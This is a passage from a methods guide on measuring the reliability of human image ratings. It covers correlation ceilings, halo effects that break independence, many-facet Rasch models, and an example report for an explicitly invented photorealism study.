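Here sᵢ² is the variance of the ratings of image i, and mᵢ is the number of people who rated it. If the averages have a variance of 0.50 and each image has three ratings with a variance of 0.60, the ceiling is √(1 − 0.20/0.50) = 0.77. Cumlin advises at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

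Cumlin tested the formula on film ratings, where some films had five ratings and others had hundreds. The averages from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.73. Squaring the new ceiling predicted a correlation of 0.72, while a standard ICC gave 0.90. Another solution is to repeatedly draw the same number of ratings for every item and average the results, as *SCRIBE* (2026) did.

The ceiling also depends on which images are tested. The validation set for *FVH-Bench* has 300 images chosen to cover the whole range of automatic scores, and the researchers warn that the correlations may not hold for an ordinary set of images. A researcher should therefore calculate the ceiling and the metric's correlation on the same images.

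The ceiling can be much higher than a typical human rater's performance. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated how fluently language learners spoke. Cronbach's alpha across raters was 0.979, so the ceiling was 0.99, but one rater's scores typically correlated with the panel's average at about 0.62. A metric that reached 0.75 would beat a typical rater and still be far below the ceiling.

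### When the ceiling doesn't hold

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent of the errors in the other measure. This is usually reasonable for a metric built without those ratings. The assumption fails when the same people supply both sets of scores, and it appears to have failed in the data that Re Depaolini and Hasson analysed. The reliability of the 25 raters' averages was 0.76 for quality and 0.67 for authenticity. If the errors were independent, the two averages could correlate at no more than √(0.76 × 0.67) = 0.71, but they correlated at 0.84.

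*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that measured correlations can exceed a ceiling by chance. With more than a thousand images, though, chance is an unlikely explanation, and a halo effect is more likely. A rater who liked a picture more than other people did probably gave it higher marks for both quality and authenticity.

Re Depaolini and Hasson trained image-recognition networks to predict authenticity. The best reached a correlation of 0.63, against a ceiling of 0.82. VGG16 and VGG19 reached 0.54 and 0.56, but mostly by predicting quality. A metric can come fairly close to the ceiling while measuring a different construct, so the researcher also has to check what it predicts when quality stays the same.

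### Rasch and item response models

The checks so far treat a rating as a number, so the step from 2 to 3 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5. Item response models instead estimate how likely a rater is to choose each answer. The usual one for panels of raters is the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to ratings of hate speech. For images, it would be

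log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = image − question − rater − stepₖ

where Pₖ is the probability of answer k. The terms on the right are the image's quality, how hard it is to get high marks on the question, how strict the rater is, and how hard it is to get from answer k − 1 to answer k. If the image's quality is 1 and the other terms are 0, a rater who is choosing between a 3 and a 4 picks the 4 with a probability of 73%. For a rater who is one unit stricter, the probability is 50%.

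The model's main benefit is that it corrects each image's score for the strictness of its raters, as long as the raters overlap. It can also reveal that a scale isn't working. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments. On a question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, but the steps were out of order, meaning that a higher answer didn't consistently require a more violent comment. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a Rasch model to separate the quality of AI output from raters' strictness and their habit of staying near the middle of the scale.

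The basic many-facet Rasch model makes assumptions that may not suit image ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists several, including that a rater is equally strict with every subject and doesn't become stricter or more lenient during the session. The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. It treats one person's liking for a particular picture as noise, though this may be the largest source of disagreement about images.

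More flexible models relax some of these assumptions but have more quantities to estimate. Like coefficient omega, for example, the graded response model that Choi and colleagues use allows some questions to separate good images from bad ones better than others. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test results these models were designed for. Kishore notes that the Rasch model, unlike generalizability theory, doesn't directly predict how reliable a study would be with more raters.

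A Rasch model is worth using when different people rate different images, or when the researcher suspects that raters aren't using the points on the scale in order. It adds little to a ranking of generators when the same people rate all the images for each prompt, because differences in their strictness largely cancel out.

### A model report

A report on an invented photorealism study could read like this:

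Twenty-four people rated 400 images, made up of one photograph and one image from each of three generators for each of 100 captions. Six raters scored all four images for a caption on four photorealism items from 1 to 5, in random order and without knowing the sources. No item had more than 38% of its answers at 5, and parallel analysis supported one factor. Coefficient omega, computed from each image's item scores averaged over its six raters, was 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93). The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.37 for one rater and 0.78 (0.72 to 0.83) for the average of six. Generator A scored 0.42 points above B (0.21 to 0.63) and B scored 0.08 above C (−0.12 to 0.27), so the order of B and C is uncertain. The intervals for these differences come from a bootstrap that resampled captions and raters. To test validity, 50 other people guessed which images were photographs, and the share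 who guessed "photograph" correlated with the photorealism score at 0.71. An automatic metric correlated with the score at 0.61, where the reliability of the six-rater average limits the correlation to about 0.88. The scores are suitable for comparing these generators on everyday scenes, but they are not reliable enough for choosing between two similar images.
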